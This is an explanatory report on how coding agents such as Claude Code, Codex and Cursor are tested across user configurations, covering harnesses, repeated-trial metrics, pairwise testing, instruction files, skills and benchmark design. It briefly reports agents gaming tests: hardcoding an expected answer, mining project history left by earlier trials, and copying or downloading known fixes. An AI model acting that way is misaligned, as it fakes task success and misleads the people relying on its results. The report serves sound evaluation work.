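# How coding agents are evaluated when every user configures them differently

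## Coding agents and how they are tested

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Programmers type a request in ordinary language and the agent works directly on their files, whereas a chatbot only returns text for them to copy into place.

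The companies that make these agents test them before each release, as they would any software. This testing is unusual because the same request can succeed one day and fail the next with nothing changed, and because hardly any two customers use the same set-up.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic's developer documentation shows how Claude Code handles the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are small programs that check whether the code in the file auth.ts does what it should.

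Before the model receives the user's request, the software around it adds the request to the end of a much longer text. This text opens with the system prompt, which contains the maker's standing instructions on how to use tools and format answers. It also includes descriptions of the available tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) and the project's instruction file, if it has one. The project's programmers write down their conventions in this file, which is typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same assembly at OpenAI, with notes on permissions and the current folder.

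The model then generates a response, which can include a tool call. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for the software to run something. In Anthropic's example, the first call runs the tests, and three fail. The software adds that output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The second response requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. The third edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and this time all three pass. The fourth contains no tool call, just a message telling the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

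The model keeps nothing between these steps, so the software has to replay the whole conversation every time, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. In a long session, the conversation eventually approaches the model's input limit. The agent then replaces the older parts with a summary, which sometimes loses early instructions. A test that finishes in four steps never triggers this summarizing.

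### Model, harness and configuration

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It consists of the system prompt, the tools, the permission rules and the code that manages the growing text. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

A configuration is everything a particular user's agent runs with, including the model, the effort level (a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts or answers), instruction files, added tools, permissions and the codebase itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several other extensions, such as connections to outside services and scripts that run automatically at set points. Two people who both use Claude Code can therefore have very different configurations.

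A test score depends on both the model and the harness, and separating their contributions takes care. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating a run. Some pairings of model and harness differed more. With one model, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, largely where the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode did not continue them. It led one of those harnesses by 14 points with another model. A maker who tests a harness with one model therefore cannot assume the result holds for another. Liu and Han kept the harnesses close to their default settings, so their average does not extend to whatever users add.

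### The parts of a test

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* ("eval" is short for evaluation) defines the terms that most of the field now uses. A task is one test with fixed inputs and a criterion for success. For the request above, it could be a copy of the project with the three failing tests, the instruction to fix them, and a rule for judging the result. Each attempt at the task is a trial. A grader decides whether the trial succeeded, and may be a program, another language model with a checklist, or a person. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common purpose.

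The guide also separates the transcript, the full record of a trial with every tool call and message, from the outcome, the state of things when the trial ends. If an agent's closing message says that all tests pass, the message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether they do pass. A sensible grader checks the files rather than the message.

Even test results can mislead. In *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalled a typical failure in which the model was asked to get a test to pass and wrote the expected answer straight into the code. A grader that ran only that test would have recorded a success. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 284 tasks from the company Scale AI, shows how much the choice of grader can change scores. Some of its tasks ask for refactoring, which means restructuring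 code without changing what it does. Judged by automatic tests alone, every model compared would have passed 60 to 80% of these tasks. The models met a checklist of engineering quality, which covered things like leftover code, about 15 to 40 percentage points less often.

### Capability tests and regression tests

Makers of coding agents use tests for two purposes, and the same score means different things in each. A capability test covers tasks the agent cannot yet do reliably, so its pass rate should start low. A regression test checks that the agent can still do what it could do before, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. A drop suggests that some change has caused a regression, meaning it has made the agent worse.

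Tasks move from the first use to the second as models improve. This happened quickly with SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 problems from popular Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Anthropic reports that models' scores rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Later, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on the 447 tasks outside the hardest group, and it passed 422. A better model could score only slightly higher on those tasks, but they would still reveal a worse one.

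A small drop in score stands out more in a regression suite than in a capability suite, partly because scores near 100% vary less by chance. With 100 tasks and one trial per task, chance alone gives a score near 50% a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a score near 99%. A 4-point drop is therefore alarming in a regression suite that scores near 99%, but unremarkable in a capability suite of the same size that scores near 50%.

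### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

A coding agent's results can vary between runs even when its set-up stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified, with ten complete runs of each set-up. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how the model picks its words did not eliminate the variation. Two trials of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the problem.

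One trial per task is therefore a weak measurement, and evaluators who run several need a way to sum them up. There are two common ones. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. The second comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, where consistency matters more than an occasional success. If each trial at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

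pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The 98% figure matters to a programmer who can easily recognise and discard bad attempts, while the 42% figure matters to someone who hands over three similar jobs and leaves for the day.

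*ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that the formula depends heavily on the trials being independent. Trials that share a machine can fail together when it runs short of memory. Earlier trials can also affect later ones, as in some internal tests where Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by examining the project history that earlier trials had left behind.

A more common mistake is to apply the formula to the average of a whole suite. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 50%, its average is again 75%, but the share of tasks it solves three times out of three is (1 + 0.5³)/2, about 56% rather than 42%. Real suites are even more uneven. Raghavendra and colleagues measured an average of 43.5% for the model GPT-5.4 in Codex. Cubing that gives 8%, yet the agent passed 29.2% of the tasks in all three trials, because it consistently solved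 some tasks and consistently failed others.

For this reason, evaluators estimate pass^k for each task and then average over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m.

### Offline evaluation and evidence from live use

The evaluations described so far are offline, meaning they use prepared tasks and no live users. An agent's maker can repeat them at will and run them on every change to the code, and nobody is harmed when the agent fails. According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, however, they create false confidence when the tasks don't match what people do. Evidence from live use comes from real work, but problems reach users before the maker detects them. It also has no answer key, so a log can show that a user undid an edit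 but not whether the edit was wrong.

Makers of coding agents combine five sources, most of them from the live side.

- The core suite is the fixed set of tasks a maker runs before shipping a change or a new model (Cursor's is CursorBench).
- Telemetry is data the product records about its own use, such as tool errors or how much of the agent's code users keep.
- An A/B test assigns live users at random to two versions and compares the results, which by Anthropic's estimate takes days or weeks.
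- Complaints, from bug reports to social media posts, bring up problems nobody thought to test for, though only a self-selected few users send them.
- Hard tasks are difficult problems that an engineer knows well and gives to each new model to see what has changed.

Anthropic's own comparison has six entries. It adds transcript reading and formal studies with trained raters but omits engineers' hard tasks. The guide's closest equivalent is the manual checks that developers make before a release, which it recommends turning into automated tests. The guide compares the combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each stopping some of what slips through the holes in the others. This works to the extent that the holes are in different places. If the test suite and the staff who try out a release both use the default settings, they will miss the same faults.

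### How testing began at Claude Code

Claude Code started with almost none of this apparatus. Cherny told Latent Space that it grew out of an experiment with a model in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The first version commented on the music Cherny was playing. Once it could write code, Cherny's immediate colleagues began using it, followed by Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The team decided to release it in February 2025 because the number of daily users inside the company was growing steeply.

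Early design decisions rested largely on impressions. To decide how the agent should find relevant code, the team compared a pre-built index of the codebase with ordinary search commands that the model issues itself. Cherny said ordinary search won "by a lot". When the hosts asked on what benchmark, the answer was "mostly vibes", plus some internal tests. The index also fell out of date as the code changed, and a copy had to be stored somewhere secure.

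Anthropic's guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to a young product tend to have large effects that a few examples can reveal. A team without tests runs into trouble later, when users report that the agent feels worse and the team has no way to check. According to the guide, the Claude Code team relied at first on feedback from staff and outside users. It then added narrow tests for concision and file edits, followed by tests for more complex behaviour such as over-engineering, which means building more than the request calls for.

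By mid-2026 the Claude Code team relied more on tests than it once had. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on the product. Shihipar recalled that the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions was built when the team had "fewer evals" and leaned on dogfooding, the use of a product by its maker's own staff. Wu described a suite of external tests, a larger internal one, and a full run of the tests for every new model. The team was also turning complaints into tests of behaviour, such as the agent's habit of stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether it should go on. When Willison asked whether all this gave the team complete confidence that a change to the system prompt improved the product, Wu said it did not.

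## Why a fixed set of tests cannot cover every configuration

To run its core suite, a maker has to settle on a configuration. Users then change almost every part of it:

- The model. GPT-5.6, for example, comes in three versions at different prices.
- The effort level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists six, from "none" to "max".
- Instruction files. A line in AGENTS.md might warn that the full test suite takes 20 minutes, so the agent should run only the relevant tests.
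- Skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. The agent loads one when a task calls for it, such as setting up automatic tests on GitHub.
- External tools. Many agents connect to other software through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, for instance to read tickets in a team's bug tracker.
- Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points. A hook that reformats every file after an edit can leave the model working from an outdated copy.
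- Subagents, which are separate agents that take over part of a job. A large model can leave the search through a codebase to a subagent on a smaller, cheaper one.
- The permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without asking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges commands before they run, as Shihipar explained to Willison.
- The operating system. A command that edits a file with the tool sed may work on Linux and fail on a Mac, where sed expects an extra argument.
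- The codebase. The projects in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, range from 151 to 26,602 files.

### How many configurations there are

Suppose an agent has ten on/off options, three models and four effort levels. That makes 2¹⁰ × 3 × 4 = 12,288 configurations. A suite of 500 tasks with three trials per task needs 1,500 runs per configuration, or about 18.4 million runs in all.

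Liu and Han paid about $0.42 per trial to run Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on their hard tasks. At that price, the 18.4 million runs would cost about $7.7 million. A large company could afford this once, but popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. Each additional on/off option also doubles the cost.

The count is also far too low because it treats an instruction file as either present or absent. The files that Gloaguen and colleagues collected range from 24 to 2,003 words, and any two may have no instructions in common. Skills are just as varied. The directory skills.sh listed more than 1.55 million in September 2026, which makes about 1.2 trillion possible pairs.

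### Pairwise testing

Software testers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. One of their answers is pairwise testing, which rests on the observation that many faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. Testers therefore choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. With three on/off options there are eight configurations, and four of them are enough:

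| Configuration | Instruction file | Formatting hook | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns of this table contain all four combinations of on and off. If the agent breaks whenever a formatting hook and subagents are both on, testing configuration 2 will reveal it.

The saving grows with the number of options. For the agent with 12,288 configurations, 12 are enough to cover every pair of settings. Three models and four effort levels already form 12 pairs, so fewer would not be enough, but the ten on/off options require no additional configurations. The suite then takes 18,000 runs instead of 18.4 million.

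The method does not guarantee that every combination of three settings is tested. No configuration in the table has all three options on, so the tests miss any fault that requires all three. In the larger design, each pairing of model and effort level occurs exactly once, with each option either on or off, so half of all combinations of a model, an effort level and an option are never tested. Covering all three-way combinations takes at least 24 configurations, and covering all four-way combinations takes at least 48.

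Such interactions may well occur in coding agents. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning of one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, these changes could be due to chance. One run can expose a fault in ordinary software that appears every time its conditions are met, as most do, but a fault in an agent may only lower the pass rate, in which case each suspicious combination needs many runs.

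Free-text settings are even harder to cover, because pairwise testing needs a list of values for each setting and nobody can list everything an instruction file might contain. A maker can include one sample file in its 12 configurations and record the instruction file setting as tested, but the results show little about how the agent behaves when a user's file contradicts the system prompt.

### One model in several harnesses

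If most settings didn't affect the results, running the test suite in one configuration would be enough to represent the others. Experiments that keep the same model but change the whole harness are a good way to check this, because they change many settings at once.

Liu and Han found that a swap changes about as many results as a rerun. Changing the model instead altered 26% of results on the hard tasks, twice as many. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a release from a year earlier. Out of 45 tasks, each score stayed within one task of the unmodified runs.

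Arjmandi (*Harness or Model?*, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its own maker's harness. The 80 tasks came from private codebases and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with models from any company. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. With a sample this small, the real differences could be several points in either direction.

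Opus came out even overall because, in Anthropic's harness, it did 9 points worse on the 61 codebase tasks but 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. If it is real, the better harness depends on the type of work, and an average over the test maker's mix of tasks is a poor guide for someone with a different mix.

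*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that three models ranked in the same order under each of three harness settings on AI research tasks. The average effect of the harness setting is small there too.

Cost varies more between harnesses than success does. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while the most expensive harness used about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) per solved task as the cheapest. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, because Vats and Golev relied on each harness's own count. Arjmandi corrected an earlier set of cost figures after discovering that some harnesses count stored, reused text as input and others don't. Liu and Han, who priced each type of token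 separately, found that costs differed by 3 to 4 times with one model and by under 10% with others.

A harness can matter a great deal when the conversation outgrows the model's input limit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one harness with the limit set at 20,480 tokens, a small fraction of what most current agents have. The first version kept the full conversation and solved 43 of 169 tasks. The second solved 72. It shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Users who work all day in one conversation can fill much larger limits too.

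Makers also adapt their harnesses to each model. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, explains how Cursor does this. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches (lists of changed lines), while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Either model can use either method, but it makes more mistakes and needs more reasoning with the unfamiliar one, so Cursor gives each model the method it was trained to use.

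Switching models in the middle of a conversation creates a configuration that rarely appears on lists of settings. The new model receives a history full of calls to tools it doesn't have, so Cursor adds instructions telling it not to use those tools. A test suite that starts every task from a fresh conversation would never test those instructions.

### The large gap reported by Endor Labs

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, reported a much larger difference in April 2026. In *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor. The 200 tasks, which extend a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, ask the agent to supply missing, security-critical code in real Python projects. Scores on hidden security tests were much closer, at 20.1% in Codex and 23.5% in Cursor.

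In June the company revised its scores, after *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that agents sometimes copied the known fix from a leftover file or reproduced it from the model's training data, including long comments from the original. With those cases removed, the functional scores were 62.6% in Codex and 84.9% in Cursor, a gap too large to be chance on 200 tasks.

Its cause is less certain. Plate looked at 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex and at least one other pairing solved. The older GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests that the cause lies in the harness or in how it was connected to the test. The connection alone can change the score greatly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

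Academic studies offer little evidence that Codex has a general handicap of this size. In Arjmandi's test, GPT-5.5 did about as well in OpenAI's harness as in deepagents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without added skills, the model scored 46.8% in Codex and 51.5% in the open-source harness OpenHands. Neither study included Cursor, so Cursor may still have a real advantage on tasks like those of Endor Labs.

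*Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a second gap, which the company found in June, when Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8% in Claude Code and 72.6% in Cursor. This comparison is weaker because each pairing had only one run per task and Cursor was serving a mixture of versions with and without reasoning at the time. The order had also changed by September, when the newer Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led the company's ranking with 87.2%, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

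Endor Labs has a commercial reason to emphasize harnesses, since its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* page advertises a product as "the security harness your coding agent is missing". Still, its results resemble those of the exceptional pairings in Liu and Han's data.

### Instruction files

Instruction files are probably the easiest part of a configuration to change. Gloaguen and colleagues tested them on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. They ran each of four pairings of agent and model with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent had generated itself. They also tried generated files on 300 older benchmark tasks.

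Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files increased it by 20 to 23%, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But the files did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner, although many of them include a project overview for that purpose.

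Khatri (2026) ran a smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, with a similar outcome. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 trials without the context file and 25 of 45 with it, while Codex passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 of 51 with it. Two of the near misses Khatri examined involved mistakes that a page of project conventions would not have prevented. In one, the agent built the requested feature but put a bug in it, and in the other, it chose the wrong design.

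In one of Khatri's three projects, the instruction file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per trial instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only a few tasks, but the warning was meant to have this effect. Pass rates don't measure it, nor do they measure whether a file makes an agent follow the team's naming rules. The two studies therefore give little reason to expect an instruction file to raise scores, but they leave open whether users like the resulting code better.

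### Skills

The two main studies of skills seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues tested 18 pairings of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that experts had selected for those tasks. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills, with ten tasks written for each skill, in four pairings of agent and model. Adding the skills raised the average share of checks passed only from 76.6% to 76.9%.

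Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raised the average effect. They measured the largest gain, 29 points, in natural science and only 12 points in software engineering, where models already know more of the usual procedures. Users may see even smaller gains because they rarely have an expert to pick the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially as agents had to choose skills themselves from a set that included irrelevant ones.

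Han and colleagues classed four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. Six out of 98 is close to what chance would produce, since a 5% threshold would misclassify up to about five skills that have no effect. Individual cases are more convincing than the totals. A skill for asyncio, a Python library for running operations concurrently, lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in all four pairings. A skill for Viper, a library for handling program settings, raised scores by 18 points on average. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, as the tasks required, but only half of the runs without the skill did.

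The skill for Vitest, a tool that runs tests on JavaScript code, is another case where a skill's value depended on the rest of the configuration. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the necessary software in only four of ten tasks and handed in untested code in the other six. With the skill, it installed the software in all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three pairings of agent and model already installed the software almost every time, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

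Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 skills switched between apparent help and apparent harm when the same model moved between Codex and Claude Code. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each task had one run per condition, and if a skill has no real effect, the sign of its measured effect is close to random.

### Shorter system prompts and conflicting instructions

Users' instructions are added to the maker's own, which makers have recently been cutting. OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and reduced token use by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%. It advises developers to treat these ranges as a rough guide and check them on their own tasks. OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of tasks or repeat runs, so the size of the score gain is hard to judge.

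The savings are easier to believe than the higher scores. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions with each step, while mini-SWE-agent sent 800. On the larger set of tasks, the two agents' average pass rates across four models were within 0.2 points of each other.

Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80% for its newest models in 2026. Shihipar told Willison that the old prompt's examples and prohibitions had constrained those models too much. Older models keep the full version, and Wu said that each model now has its own prompt. A user who switches to a cheaper model therefore also changes the system prompt.

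One reason for the cut was that instructions from different sources can conflict. The system prompt, the instruction file and any skills reach the model as one long text, written by people who never coordinated with each other. Shihipar, speaking as the model, described the confusion: "I've got this skill that says this and the system prompt says this." Wu gave the example of a rule in the system prompt to always verify changes to the visible part of a program. The rule is good advice for a new page, but a nuisance when a user asks for a quick fix to one phrase. The team replaced it with softer wording about when running the program is worthwhile.

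Han and colleagues recorded a conflict between a skill and a task. The task asked for four workflow files, which tell GitHub how to test and publish code, in a folder named ci. Without a skill, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for such files, with a different folder in its first line. With the skill loaded, the agent used the template's folder and failed 14 checks. An early version of SkillsBench had similar cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, notes that agents did worse with skills on 16 of the benchmark's 84 tasks, and that the worst losses came where the model already did well and the skill added conflicting guidance.

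Such faults are hard for a maker to find in advance because they appear only when the skill is combined with the system prompt or with a particular request. The system prompt alone passes the core suite, and the skill may work well on the tasks its author had in mind.

### Whether most users keep the defaults

A good objection to counting configurations is that if most people never change the settings, a suite run on the default configuration covers most real use, and the other 12,287 configurations hardly matter. People do tend to keep defaults. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort level in 2026, most users kept the new one.

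Even if most users keep any given default, far fewer may keep all of them. Suppose that 90% of users keep the default for each of twelve settings (the ten options, the model and the effort level). If these choices are independent, only 0.9¹², or 28%, of users have the complete default configuration. If the same tenth of users make all the changes, the figure is 90%. The real figure is probably between these, because a person who writes hooks is also more likely to install skills. Makers could measure it from their telemetry. They would do well to measure the share of work done in the default configuration as well as the share of users who keep it, since heavy users probably change more settings.

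The codebase has no default at all. Everyone brings their own, including the many users who never open the settings.

The experiments give the objection some support. Most instruction files, skills and harness swaps barely changed pass rates. A maker's score on its default configuration is therefore a fair estimate of how other configurations do on average, at least for similar tasks. But it is a poor way to find exceptions, such as the misplaced workflow files or the responses that OpenCode cut short with one model. A maker with limited money could run the full suite on the default configuration, run a shorter one on the combinations most common in its telemetry, and rely on evidence from live use for the rest.

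### How a team can test its own set-up

A team that uses a coding agent has an easier problem than the maker, because it needs to test only its own configuration. To find out whether its instruction file is worth having, it can run the same tasks with and without the file. Khatri's experiment is a workable template:

1. Collect finished changes from the team's own project that came with tests. Restore the code to its earlier state, give the agent the description of the change, and keep the tests back for grading.
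2. Delete the later project history and block access to the web. In early runs where Liu and Han had left the web open, 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix.
3. Run each task several times with the file and several times without it. Keep the model, effort level, harness version and all other settings the same.
4. Average the trials for each task, and compare the two averages task by task. Record time, tokens and cost as well.

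Running 20 tasks three times under each of two conditions takes 120 runs. Gloaguen and colleagues paid $1.15 to $1.30 per run for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, so 120 runs would cost about $150.

The result may still be inconclusive. Suppose that, of 20 tasks, five go better with the file, one goes worse and 14 come out the same. Chance alone could explain this, since six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as five to one 22% of the time. In Khatri's simulations, a test with 17 tasks and three trials each detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a difference of 10 points reliably takes about 120 to 200 tasks, and adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones.

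Which tasks are useful also depends on the agent. If an agent always solves a task or never does, no instruction file can change the result, so the useful tasks are borderline ones, which the agent solves some of the time. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both Claude Code and Codex, six were borderline for only one of the two agents. A team that switches agents should therefore choose its tasks again.

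Small teams can learn more by checking whether each instruction has its intended effect. If the file tells the agent to use uv, they can count how often it does. Effects on behaviour are often large enough to show up in a handful of runs, as they were for Gloaguen and colleagues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that evidence that an agent read and followed a file shows only that the instructions reached it, and that the benefit has to appear in completed tasks or lower costs. This caution applies to an overview of the codebase but not to a naming rule, where following the rule is itself the benefit.

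OpenAI recommends starting with a prompt that already works, then removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. This is more informative than deleting the whole instruction file, because the file might contain one useful warning and three pages that only add cost.

Few customers seem to get this far. When a member of Willison's audience asked whether Anthropic would build more tools for making tests, Wu said that tools were less of a constraint than the skill of writing a good test, and that customers take a long time to build high-quality ones. The researchers had similar difficulties. Free software for running such experiments exists, and Liu and Han used some, as did Li and colleagues. But Khatri screened 84 candidate tasks to find four more borderline ones, and wrongly discarded eight difficult tasks because of a faulty measure of effort.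 Arjmandi had to correct 51 of 179 task descriptions after review.

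## Building and reading a core test suite

Good tasks are also slow to write, and makers have to keep writing new ones because the old ones become too easy as models improve. Cursor has published an unusual amount about its suite, CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. The company uses it to compare models and to test changes to its harness.

### Where the tasks come from

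A CursorBench task starts with code that an engineer has already committed. The Cursor Blame tool traces the code back to the request the engineer gave the agent, as *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains. After some cleaning, the request becomes the prompt and the committed code becomes the reference answer. Much of this code is private, so a model is less likely to have seen the answer in training.

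The prompts are as short and vague as real requests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. The reference solutions are longer, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's testing, describes a task whose whole prompt is a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong module, so the agent has to question that diagnosis.

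Cursor has published two tasks in more detail. In one, the user complains that a job reported failure after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded, and points the agent to a code file and some logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in esbuild, a tool that converts newer JavaScript features into older ones, so an agent that looks only at the source file will not find it. The converted program kept the error from the first attempt and raised it again at the end.

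Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A task with a vague prompt can meet this standard if the right result is definite. In Cursor's other published task, the user pastes an example of garbled chat output and asks how common the problem is in 954 files. The agent has to work out what counts as garbled, but there is an exact number to find. Vagueness becomes unfair when several results are reasonable and the grader accepts only one. For example, some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place.

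Failures are another source of tasks. Anthropic recommends going through the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the problems that affect users most. Wu told Willison that when a code change causes an incident, the Claude Code team adds that change to the tests for its automated code reviewer, which should have caught it.

Cursor's suite may have too few of the tasks that agents handle worst, because a request that an engineer gave up on leaves no committed code to trace. The engineers also build a coding agent for a living, so their sessions are unlikely to include a beginner's first website or a bank's thirty-year-old payment system.

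### Freezing the environment

A trial is repeatable only if the agent has the codebase as it was when the engineer made the request, with the same logs and installed software. Cursor runs each trial in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the others. It also fixes the versions of its server software and editor for every evaluation, so that the agent has the same tools a user would.

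Such environments break easily. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble.

The machines that run the tests can also change the score without anything visibly breaking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed a trial as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the official system tolerated brief excesses.

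Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks with six levels of resources. Tripling the strict limit reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, since most of the trials that had hit those errors would have failed anyway. The success rate rose when resources increased further, and with no limit it was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit.

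The extra memory had allowed new ways to solve the tasks. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use little memory to models that make good use of heavy tools.

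The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic concludes that a leaderboard lead of under 3 points deserves scepticism unless both agents ran on matching set-ups. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when busy, though it did not measure this.

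Adding tasks does not remove this kind of error, because a memory limit shifts many results in the same direction. A maker comparing two versions of its agent should run both on the same machines during the same hours. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and it now allows eight hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time.

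### Graders and reference solutions

Anthropic's guide illustrates grading with the task of fixing a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password. Automatic tests check that the program now rejects empty and missing passwords. A language model judges code quality against a checklist, and other programs scan the code for common errors. A last check confirms that the security log recorded the blocked login. Most real tasks need only the tests and the checklist.

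CursorBench uses an agent as its grader, which can accept several different solutions. This suits vague prompts, since tests written around one engineer's solution could reject a valid alternative. But the grader can also be wrong. Anthropic advises comparing a model's grades with those of human experts, letting the model answer "Unknown", and using a separate judge for each quality on the checklist.

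A checklist also needs rules for combining its items, or else code that doesn't work will earn points for being tidy. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one approach, in which some items are "blockers", faults that would make the person in charge of a project refuse the code. Code with any blocker scores zero, and all other code receives a weighted score.

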